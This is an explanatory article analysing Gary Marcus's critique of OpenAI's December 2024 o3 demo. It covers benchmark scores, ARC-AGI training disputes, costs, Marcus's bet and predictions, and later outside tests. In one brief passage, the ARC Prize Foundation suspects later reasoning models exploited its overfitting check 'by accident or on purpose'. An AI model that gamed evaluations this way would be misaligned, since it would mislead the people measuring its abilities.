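# Gary Marcus on OpenAI's o3 demo: the December 2024 argument and how its predictions fared

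## What OpenAI showed on 20 December 2024

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. He has lately been best known for his view that AI is "wildly overhyped", as Platformer recounts in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed a model called o3 in a livestream of a little over twenty minutes. Marcus responded the next day with *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect in 2025*, arguing that a curated demo revealed little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. Within days he followed it with a bet and *25 AI Predictions for 2025*.

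o3 is a reasoning model: a language model that its developer has trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. An ordinary language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, starts on its answer at once. A reasoning model first produces a "chain of thought", in which it can try an approach, drop it and start again. OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to good results more likely. That works most easily where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and code. OpenAI's researcher Nat McAleese said the models were still "just" large language models with this training added, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

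Such a model can use more computation on a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought, or its operator can run it many times on the same question and keep the most common answer. *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) pointed out that in OpenAI's charts, the shaded parts of the bars for o1, o3's predecessor, showed the result of this kind of majority vote over 64 attempts.

### The livestream

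Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not launch o3 that day. Outsiders could get access only through the programme described in OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, which was open to applications from safety researchers until 10 January 2025. The live demonstration used o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, which wrote a small program and then a script to grade its own answers to a science test. A presenter said the team had practised a lot the day before. These details come from Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a transcript of the stream. The presenters showed o3 itself only as numbers on charts, most of which Simon Willison copied into his *Live blog* (2024) during the stream.

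| Benchmark | Content | Earlier score | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software tasks | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% |
| Codeforces | programming contests (a rating, not a percentage) | 1891 (o1) | 2727 |
| FrontierMath | very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics | under 2% (any model) | just over 25% |

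For scale, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, a former competitive programmer, put his own best contest rating at about 2500.

The FrontierMath jump is the most striking result in the table and the hardest to interpret. The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark from problems that, Chen said, would take professional mathematicians hours or days. According to a forum post titled *o3*, a quarter of the problems are at the level of a mathematical olympiad or an undergraduate course, half are at the level of graduate exams, and a quarter are at early research level. A model could therefore reach 25% without solving any from the top tier. But Second Thoughts, in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, quotes the Epoch mathematician Elliot Glazer, who found that about 40% of the problems models had solved so far came from the easiest tier, 50% from the middle and 10% from the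 hardest.

OpenAI's chart also had two bars for o3, one at about 7% and one at about 25%, but the company did not explain the difference. The lower bar may have come from a single attempt per problem, according to a guess in the forum post. If so, 7% is the figure to compare with the old 2%. Epoch AI later disclosed, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and had the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them. This access makes "unpublished" a weaker safeguard than it sounded on the stream, though it does not prove that OpenAI trained on the questions.

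### How an ARC-AGI-1 task works

The last big result came from outside the company. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, joined the stream to announce o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has a tiny example, in which each digit stands for a colour:

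```
Example 1      Example 2      Example 3      Test
1 0    1 1     0 0    4 4     0 0    6 6     0 0    ? ?
0 0 →  1 1     4 0 →  4 4     6 0 →  6 6     0 8 →  ? ?
```

In every example one cell differs from the background, and the output is a grid filled with that cell's colour. So the answer to the test is a grid of four 8s. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right.

Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and less obvious rules. In one that Kamradt showed on the stream, the solver has to count the coloured cells inside each yellow square and draw a border to match. Chen got it at once, though Kamradt said no AI system had. The puzzles need only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and no language or school knowledge. Since every task follows a different rule, memorising old tasks should not help much with a new one.

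*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes four sets of tasks. The public training set has 400 easier tasks that teach the format and the basic concepts. A second public set has 400 harder tasks that researchers use to check their own progress. The semi-private set has 100 hard tasks that the foundation keeps off the public internet and uses to test commercial models. It is only semi-private because testing a company's model means sending the tasks to the company's servers, where they could leak. The fully private set has another 100 tasks for competition entries that run offline.

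### The scores

ARC Prize ran the model on the semi-private set at two settings that OpenAI chose. Chollet published the results the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The tested model, o3-preview, never went on sale.

| Run on 100 semi-private tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens generated | Cost per task (current estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
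| Smaller run | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Larger run, about 172 times the compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

A sample is one complete attempt by the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same set, and o1 had scored 32% at its highest setting.

OpenAI had prepared the model for this test. It told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks, and gave no further details. On the stream a presenter said that ARC had long been a target for the company; another seems to have added, though the transcript is garbled at this point, that OpenAI had done nothing specific for it. Training on those tasks broke no rule, since that is what the set is for. It does spoil the comparison with GPT-4o, which got its 5% from a plain prompt and a single attempt. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3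 without the ARC training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how many of the points came from it. (When ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compared o3-preview with the different o3 that OpenAI had by then released, it wrote more loosely of 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset".)

It is fairer to compare o3 with the systems that other people had built specifically for ARC. The best of these had scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. o3's smaller run beat that by 22 points, which is a large gain but much smaller than a jump from single digits. Scores in the lower half of the scale are also less informative than they seem. Chollet and colleagues found that the entries to the 2020 competition, which all searched blindly through combinations of simple operations, had together solved 49% of the private tasks.

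ARC Prize treats a score as suspect when a system does more than ten points better on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones. o3-preview passed this check, scoring 82.8% and 91.5% on the public tasks in its two runs, seven and four points above its semi-private scores. The check would catch a model that had memorised public answers, but not one that had practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) came to believe that later reasoning models had exploited this weakness, by accident or on purpose, though its evidence there concerns Google's Gemini 3, not o3-preview.

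Kamradt called 85% comparable to human performance, which made o3's 87.5% a milestone. But human scores depend on who is tested. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. According to Second Thoughts, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk averaged only a little above the 76% o3 scored in its smaller run.

### The cost

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. By current estimates, the smaller run cost about 5 times as much per task, and the larger run about 900 times as much. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks in a hundred than the smaller one and cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task solved.

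These dollar figures are less certain than the scores. OpenAI never set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize has had to estimate the cost by multiplying the token counts by another model's price. The first version of its report gave $6,677 for the smaller run on the 400 public tasks, about $17 each, but no cost for the larger run, as Willison noted in his link post on the report (2024). Multiplying the $17 by 172 gives about $2,900 a task for the larger run, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reports an early ARC Prize estimate of about $3,400. In March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which put the larger run at up to $30,000 a task. In December 2025 it switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for *o3-pro* output, and arrived at the $26 and $4,560 above.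 Only the assumed price changed, and on any of these assumptions the larger run cost hundreds or thousands of times a person's fee. Chollet expected the gap to close fairly quickly.

### Chollet's reading

Chollet had argued for years that language models could not do what his puzzles require, but he wrote in his report that o3 had done it. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that people would have to update their intuitions about AI.

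Chollet described a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits and runs it on the input. This can make it very skilled at familiar tasks, but it has no program to fetch for a new kind of task and can't combine old pieces into a new one on the spot. Chollet thought o3 gained this ability by searching. He suggested that it explores many possible chains of thought, each a sort of plain-English program for solving the puzzle, while a second model judges which ones look promising. He compared this to how the game-playing system AlphaZero searches through possible moves, and said he was speculating.

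He also saw two weaknesses in it. A program written in English cannot be run and checked against the examples as computer code can, so another model has to evaluate it, and that model may make mistakes on unfamiliar problems. He believed the system also depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learns by playing against itself.

Interconnects rejected the AlphaZero comparison. It described o3 as one language model that writes one chain of thought at a time, and said the large run just took a vote over 1,024 of them. The token counts favour this simpler account. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run made about 170 times as many attempts rather than longer ones. This does not show how OpenAI picked the final answer, but an elaborate search is hardly needed to explain the cost.

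The dispute is about how the model worked, and its outcome doesn't affect Chollet's main claim that a model had solved new puzzles its predecessors could not. The foundation still held this view in 2026, when *ARC-AGI-3* credited o1 and o3 with the first signs of "non-zero fluid intelligence" in systems based on language models. Fluid intelligence is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

Chollet did not think these results made o3 AGI, and nobody on the stream had said that it was. "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI," he wrote. Even with the larger compute budget, the model failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, some of them very easy for people. Willison described one in which the solver only had to draw lines between blue squares and turn blue any rectangle the lines crossed. Chollet took such failures as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence,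 but some may have come from trouble perceiving the grids rather than trouble reasoning about them. OpenAI's model received the grids as rows of digits, and Second Thoughts cites an analysis by Mikel Bober-Irizar in which o3 did worse as grids grew larger and often had the right idea but skipped a row or got the size of the grid wrong.

By Chollet's own test, AGI would have arrived when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. He expected to produce such tasks himself within months, in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. He wrote that early data suggested o3 might score under 30% on it, even with the large computing budget, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%.

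## Marcus's argument and his predictions

Marcus called o3's best results "truly impressive", considered its scores on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath major advances, and wrote that he was "not saying we will never get AGI". He disagreed with people who took the demo as proof that AGI had arrived or was close. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identified a few of them in *o3, Oh My*. Evan Mays, who worked on OpenAI's preparedness team, posted that o3 was AGI and later deleted the post. Yana Welinder made the same claim, then revised it to "partial AGI". Marcus made five arguments against this view, some stronger than others.

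### A demo without outside access

OpenAI chose what to show in the o3 demo, and the public could not try the model. Marcus argued that nobody should assume o3 was reliable until many people had used it on many kinds of tasks. He cited two earlier demos. In May 2024 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, demonstrated a tutor running on GPT-4o that the public still could not get seven months later. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube, but this never led to anything the public could try.

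These cases show that an OpenAI demo is a poor guide to what people will soon be able to use, but they don't show that the demonstrated results were false, as a sceptic about o3's scores would need to. They are also selective. As Zvi noted, OpenAI had let people use o1-preview, an early version of o3's predecessor, in September 2024. It was only starting safety tests on o3 at the time of the demo, which is a legitimate reason to hold a model back.

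The complaint is weakest for ARC-AGI-1, because ARC Prize itself ran the model on tasks it keeps off the public internet. Marcus acknowledged that this was arguably an exception. For the other scores, the public had only OpenAI's word. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the development of FrontierMath. This funding supports Marcus's complaint better than either of his own examples. Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, in an updated version of its paper on the benchmark, but few people noticed and Marcus's post does not mention it.

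### Necessary but not sufficient

Marcus wrote that passing ARC "may be necessary but certainly not sufficient for AGI". Chollet had said much the same in his report, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that people were reading too much into the ARC result. A day or so later, Marcus's follow-up, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, cited Brenden Lake, a New York University professor, who thought the test should never have had "AGI" in its name. The test leaves out factual accuracy, common sense and compositionality, the ability to combine known parts into new wholes.

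Marcus's logic is sound, and few informed people disputed it, but it does not settle how much the result should have changed anyone's mind. If passing ARC is necessary for AGI, then failing it is a good argument that language models are not on the way there, and they had failed it ever since GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. After o3, that argument no longer held. As Marcus insisted, this does not prove that language models are on the way to AGI, but it is a reason to think it more likely, and he wrote little about how much more likely.

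### Distribution shift

The post's main argument is that success on the problems shown on the stream need not carry over to open-ended tasks. Nearly everything on the stream, Marcus observed, was mathematics, coding or IQ-style puzzles. In these areas a developer can foresee roughly what the problems will look like and generate practice problems in bulk. Developers can't do this for open-ended tasks, because nobody can foresee their form and no program can check their answers. Marcus repeated the point in an essay that Fortune (2025) published in February, suggesting that companies all showed off the same maths and coding benchmarks because they could produce "massive amounts of verified data" in those areas.

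Behind this is a problem he had worked on since 1998: distribution shift, the gap between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it meets in use. His standard example is tiny. A neural network has to copy a binary number from its input to its output, but during training it sees only even numbers:

```
Training            2 = 0010 → 0010
                   12 = 1100 → 1100
New even number    14 = 1110 → 1110   correct
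New odd number     15 = 1111 → 1110   wrong (14)
```

Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the network copied the numbers it had seen and some even numbers it had not, but failed on every odd number. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the last output was always 0 in training. In a simple network of this type, each output has its own connections, so practice on the other digits does not train the last one. People given the task usually copy the odd numbers without trouble, according to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021).

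*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that this failure is unavoidable for some networks on rules such as "both letters are the same". Suppose a network learns this rule from words that use only the letters A to X, with a separate input for each letter, and then has to judge YY and YZ. Swapping Y and Z in the second position doesn't change the training data, which contains neither letter, or the learning procedure. The network must therefore rate the two words the same, though only YY follows the rule. If the letters share inputs, the network can partly succeed.

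Other designs avoid the problem. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) described a convolutional network that solves the even-number task. Such a network applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Marcus acknowledged fixes of this kind in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), where he wrote that people could hack together any number of solutions to the copying task, which he used only as an illustration. His broader claim was that networks do well within the range of their training examples and poorly beyond it. How poorly depends on the design, the encoding and the data, so the results of a toy network from 1998 can't be used to predict how well o3 would generalize.

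For new support, he cited *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), in which Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small language models on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 words. In one task, the model turns a statement into a question. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so moving either the first or the main auxiliary to the front gives the same question. All the training questions were ambiguous in this way, but the test used sentences in which the first auxiliary is not the main one. With "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and only a model that has learned to find the main auxiliary gets the question right.

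Every model scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. Results on the unfamiliar kind depended on what else the model had been trained to do. The researchers also trained some models to copy statements word for word. The models failed to learn the correct rule in all 50 training runs when none of those statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing". They strongly favoured the correct rule when every statement had such a clause.

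Marcus wrote that the paper "makes this point yet again", which is half right. A perfect score on familiar sentences did not predict how well a model would handle unfamiliar ones. But models of the same design did generalise once their training data had the right structure, and the practice that helped came from a different task. A defender of o3 could hope that practice on maths and code likewise teaches habits that are useful elsewhere. An experiment with 72 words cannot show whether that happens at o3's scale.

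Marcus saw "zero evidence" in the demo that o3 worked reliably in open-ended domains, and he was right. But he also noted that OpenAI had hardly tested it there, so the lack of evidence was a reason to withhold judgement rather than to expect failure. His list of what OpenAI did show left out the doctoral-level science questions, on which o3 also did well. These questions have fixed answers that a computer can check, so they fit his argument, but they make o3 look less narrow than he suggested.

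Marcus's critics agreed with him on the facts more than the tone of the dispute implied. Like Marcus, Zvi expected models of this type to be best at maths and coding, where answers are easiest to check. He wrote that o3 would be AGI if it were as good at most tasks as it was at those, and added, "It is not." But Zvi thought o3 might already be at AGI level in coding, and that coding matters most, so general AGI would probably follow soon. Marcus saw only a narrow strength. They disagreed about whether the skills that are easy to train will help produce the others, and nothing shown in December 2024 could settle that.

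### Cost

Marcus had seen estimates that each call to o3 cost $1,000, and that running it on ARC cost about 1,000 times what workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk would charge. The second estimate was for the most accurate version and is close to ARC Prize's current estimate, though the smaller run was far cheaper.

He then argued that o3 would be a poor bargain even if it became a thousand times cheaper, because it was still not as good as the science and engineering graduates at the top of ARC Prize's chart. He was comparing o3's price with what ordinary workers were paid, but its performance with that of graduates. A thousandfold cut would make the larger run slightly cheaper than the people ARC Prize had paid, and that run had scored well above the average Mechanical Turk worker.

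Most of the replies, like Chollet's, were about the trend in cost. Altman said that o3-mini would beat o1 on many coding tasks at a much lower price. Zvi partly agreed with Marcus. He said few tasks justify spending $10,000 or more on one slow query, especially if the answer may be wrong, so OpenAI could not keep making progress by spending more per query. The cost was a fair objection to o3 as a product in December 2024, but it has little bearing on whether o3 was a step towards general intelligence.

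### The missing name

Marcus wrote that if o3 were robust across most problems, "they would have called it GPT-5". He took the choice of name as a strong hint that the model's scope was limited.

The name "o3" was weak evidence about how robust the model was. OpenAI was running two lines of models at the time, the GPT line and the o line of reasoning models, and a model from the o line would get an o name whether it was robust or not. As Zvi pointed out, a company would pursue both lines and combine them if both worked. Even the number had little to do with capability. OpenAI skipped "o2", and Willison (2024) passed on a rumour before the stream that this was because another company's brand already had the name. A name can still carry some information, since a company with a general breakthrough has every reason to advertise it. Zvi reasoned in a similar way when he wrote that OpenAI would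 be communicating very differently if it had AGI.

OpenAI released a model named GPT-5 in 2025, and Marcus called it "underwhelming". This does not strictly refute him, because he had said that a robust model would get the name, which leaves open that a less robust one might get it too. But if OpenAI gave the name to a model he considered unreliable, the name was a poor measure of robustness, and its absence from o3 was very weak evidence that o3 was not robust.

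### The dispute over ARC training

After the post appeared, people argued on X over OpenAI's use of ARC tasks in training o3. In the follow-up, Marcus wrote that an ordinary viewer would have thought o3 took the test after seeing only a few examples per puzzle, as a person would. In fact it had trained on hundreds of public tasks, and Altman's remark that OpenAI had not "targeted" the test added to the confusion. Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was also disappointed, because he had hoped that a system near AGI would not need specific training for a task.

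Marcus also objected to OpenAI's and Chollet's graphs, which both left out work by other groups, including Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, whose result he placed about halfway between o1 and o3. Four months later, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, he put the laboratory's best score at 61%, though he was unsure whether the measures matched. The best purpose-built system had beaten o1 by more than 20 points on the semi-private set, so readers who saw a chart of only OpenAI's models would have overestimated o3's lead by that much.

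Marcus's most important complaint was that nobody had tested o3 without the ARC training. He argued that without such a test, o3 couldn't be compared directly with people. Chollet publicly agreed that such a test would have been the best thing to present.

The main reply was that the test's rules allow such training. Marcus conceded that the test was "legit relative to the test's rules" but objected to the impression OpenAI had given. Zvi went further and thought the details were to o3's credit. Earlier leading systems had trained on much larger collections of synthetic puzzles, while o3 had seen about 300 tasks and got a one-line instruction to find the rule. People also practise for tests. Rythm Garg of OpenAI added that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that the final model had no further tuning for the test, and that the team had not been thinking about ARC when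 it trained o3. That last statement is hard to reconcile with the presenter's remark on the stream that ARC had long been a target.

Chollet, who designed the test, knew about the training and still called the result a breakthrough. His judgement counts for more than most, but he also had no score for a version of o3 without that training. Marcus was right that OpenAI had left out the most informative experiment, though he had no evidence that o3 would have done badly in it.

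### The first forecasts

About an hour before the stream, Marcus posted three predictions about what OpenAI would show, and he reproduced them as an image in his post. The next day he wrote that, as he had predicted, people were amazed and did not get to try the model, and that it would at best prove reliable "for some kinds of problems, and not others". The first two predictions were safe. Shortly before the stream, OpenAI titled it "Early evals for OpenAI o3", and Willison correctly guessed from this that there would be no model to use. The third prediction is Marcus's argument about distribution shift, stated as a forecast.

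On 21 December, Marcus also predicted that in 2025 many AI influencers and perhaps some companies would claim that AGI had arrived, and that "almost nobody" would define it. He had published his own criteria in 2022 and offered to bet money on them. He closed, though, by endorsing a demand on X for reasoning frameworks that "ensure correctness" and logical consistency. A commenter on Marcus's post objected that humans are not intelligent by this standard.

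### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December Marcus made a more exact prediction in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which sets out a bet between him and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years. Marcus bet that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if he wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

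| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

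A panel of judges will decide. Ten separate systems would not count, but a system with some tailoring to each task may, with the tailoring taking roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. The two men left out robotics. They later narrowed the mathematics task to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, and defined success as 20 out of 20 test papers.

Both agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Only six tasks are below the top level (the last row), so AI would have to complete at least two at that level, which most people could not do. One commenter thought the book, screenplay and discovery tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and told Marcus that the terms probably favored him.

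At these stakes, Brundage needs more than about a 91% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. Zvi, who had heard the stakes were $19,000 against $1,000, thought Brundage had offered longer odds than necessary, unless Marcus was admitting that he would probably lose. Marcus and Brundage later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

### The 25 predictions

Marcus published his predictions for 2025 around New Year, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. Shortened versions follow.

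| No. | Prediction for 2025 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AGI | High |
| 2 | No single system solves more than four of the ten tasks in the bet | High |
| 3 | AI models bring in modest profits or none; chip makers do well | High |
| 4 | US consumers get little protection from regulation; much of the world looks to Europe | High |
| 5 | AI safety institutes give guidance but have little legal power | High |
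| 6 | Generative AI remains unreliable | High |
| 7 | Hallucinations (invented facts) persist | High |
| 8 | Reasoning errors persist | High |
| 9 | AI agents get endless hype but are far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | High |
| 10 | Nobody releases a humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the cartoon housekeeper | High |
| 11 | OpenAI keeps previewing products months or years before they are solid, affordable and widely available | High |
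| 12 | AI replaces few radiologists, if any | High |
| 13 | Truly driverless cars stay limited to a modest number of cities | High |
| 14 | Copyright lawsuits continue | High |
| 15 | Power use rises, and few AI companies are open about theirs | High |
| 16 | AI replaces less than 10% of the work force, probably less than 5% | High |
| 17 | The three predictions made before the o3 stream stand | High |
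| 18 | No company gains a lasting technical lead; US and Chinese models converge | Medium |
| 19 | Few companies and fewer consumers adopt o3 at wide scale, because of price and robustness | Medium |
| 20 | Companies experiment with AI but remain tentative about large-scale use | Medium |
| 21 | Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall | Medium |
| 22 | Sora, OpenAI's video generator, still has trouble with physics | Medium |
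| 23 | Neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, becomes much more prominent | Medium |
| 24 | Generative AI may play an important part in a large-scale cyberattack | Low |
| 25 | There could still be no "GPT-5 level" model | Low |

The first prediction is the headline, "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year". Marcus aimed it at Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Musk's guess was easy to dispute, since many people who thought AI was advancing fast did not expect AGI within a year either. The second prediction is riskier and more useful, because it includes a number and the bet defines the tasks.

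About half of Marcus's predictions are that something will "continue", and many of them have no threshold for being wrong. He predicted that hallucinations would "continue to haunt" generative AI, for example, but did not specify how rare they would have to become for him to be wrong. Predictions 6, 7 and 8 also overlap so much that they would probably all be right or all be wrong, so a tally of correct predictions would count nearly the same one three times.

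Marcus's last prediction is the closest to his post's argument. He defined a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap "across the board", by community consensus. He wrote that 2025 might not bring such a model, but instead more models like o1, strong wherever developers can create good synthetic data and only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. This is what one would expect if he was right about distribution shift. He gave the prediction low confidence.

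## o3 tested outside OpenAI in 2025

On 16 April 2025, nearly four months after the livestream, OpenAI released a model called o3 and a smaller one called o4-mini. Outsiders could now run their own tests, and ARC Prize published its results on 22 April. It tested both models at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. The table covers only the two lower levels because both models returned too few answers at the highest level to score.

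| | o3, low effort | o3, medium effort | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% | 53% | 21% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | $1.22 | $2.52 | $0.05 | $0.23 |

The released version of o3 scored well below the 75.7% and 87.5% that o3-preview had reached on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, which had come out in March, it solved fewer than 3% of tasks. Chollet had guessed that o3 would score under 30% on that test and a smart person over 95%. The average person scores about 60%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, though every task was solved by at least two testers.

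At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and mostly timed out or returned nothing on the rest. It got 82% of the 37 it answered right, which is close to the December scores but not comparable with them. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were right more often, and that o3 also tended to fail the missing tasks at lower effort. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize treated 82% as an upper bound and kept the result off its leaderboard.

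OpenAI told ARC Prize that released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. It could take images as well as text, it had less computing power to use on each question, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, not even on the public training set. The Decoder added that the released model was smaller.

### The replication dispute

Marcus responded with the essay *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*. He quoted ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, who had reported that the high-effort test used up a budget of more than $50,000 and returned results for fewer than half the tasks. Marcus concluded that none of the models OpenAI had released as o3 could reliably do what the December demo showed. He wrote that he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud.

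Replicating a result means repeating the measurement on the same system, and nobody outside OpenAI could do that with o3-preview. ARC Prize had measured that model itself, and in April it still described those scores as verified. A smaller model with less computing power and no ARC training would probably score lower even if the December result was sound. So the April scores are not evidence that the December scores were false, and the comparison with Theranos is unfair. Marcus also called o3-medium "a different model", but it is the released o3 at a lower setting. He gave its score as 56%, but ARC Prize published 53%.

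Marcus's claims about what customers got held up better. The model OpenAI sold as o3 was weaker than the one it had demonstrated under that name. In August 2025, eight months after the demo, o3-preview still had the highest score on ARC-AGI-1 by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, so nobody could buy a model that matched its score. This fits his prediction that OpenAI would keep previewing products long before they were ready.

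The April test also bears on Marcus's best question from December, how o3 would have done without the ARC training. The released o3 scored 53%, against 32% for o1 and 53.6% for the best system built specifically for ARC. So a general model could close most of the gap between o1 and the specialised systems without OpenAI training it on the test's own examples. It is still unknown how much the training added to o3-preview's score, because o3-preview and the released o3 also differed in size, computing power and tuning.

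The assurance "not directly trained" is also weaker than it sounds, because the public ARC tasks are widely available online and ARC Prize thought released o3 had probably seen some of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect of such exposure. The test prompts contain only digits and never mention ARC or colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on one of the puzzles, wrote of a green 3 and a magenta 6, the colours ARC uses for those digits. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this familiarity raises scores.

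### FrontierMath

The doubts about FrontierMath began in January 2025, when Epoch AI explained how much access OpenAI had to the benchmark. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the company's involvement without permission. Epoch asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before the o3 livestream. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that set could not have served as a check on the December score. The main safeguard was OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on the material, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu told critics, according to The Decoder.

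Epoch then ran its own tests. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved 32% of the problems, but Epoch measured 11%. Epoch measured about 10% for the released o3, while OpenAI had announced just over 25% for o3-preview. As BusinessGhana pointed out, the lower of the two bars on OpenAI's December chart roughly matched Epoch's figure for o3, so OpenAI had published a realistic number along with the one it announced on stage.

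Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run code and try again), given the model more computation, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The second reason is well supported. Mark Chen had said on the stream that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", as Candid.Technology reports, and Epoch's tests allowed much less computation. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models kept reaching the old limit.

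Glazer, who had seen the reasoning behind o3-mini's high score, described extremely long chains of thought in which the model caught its own errors and backtracked before settling on a solution. This fits a model using a lot of computation better than one reciting stored answers. He was also fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported o3-mini doing almost as well on the hardest tier as on the whole set, while Epoch found that it did much better on the easiest tier. More computation alone does not obviously explain this difference.

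Some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained on the answers. If it had trained the released o3 on them, the model should have scored far above 10% in Epoch's test, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems. This result is weaker evidence about o3-preview, which was a different model. But a model could score 25% without training on the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 38% in Epoch's own test, and Google had no access to the solutions OpenAI had.

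### Olympiad proofs

Fresh competition problems avoid the question of access, because no company can have trained on them. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). The olympiad requires a full proof for each problem, not just a final number as on the AIME, where o3-preview had scored 96.7%. Each model tried every problem four times, and former olympiad contestants graded each proof out of 7, for a maximum total of 42.

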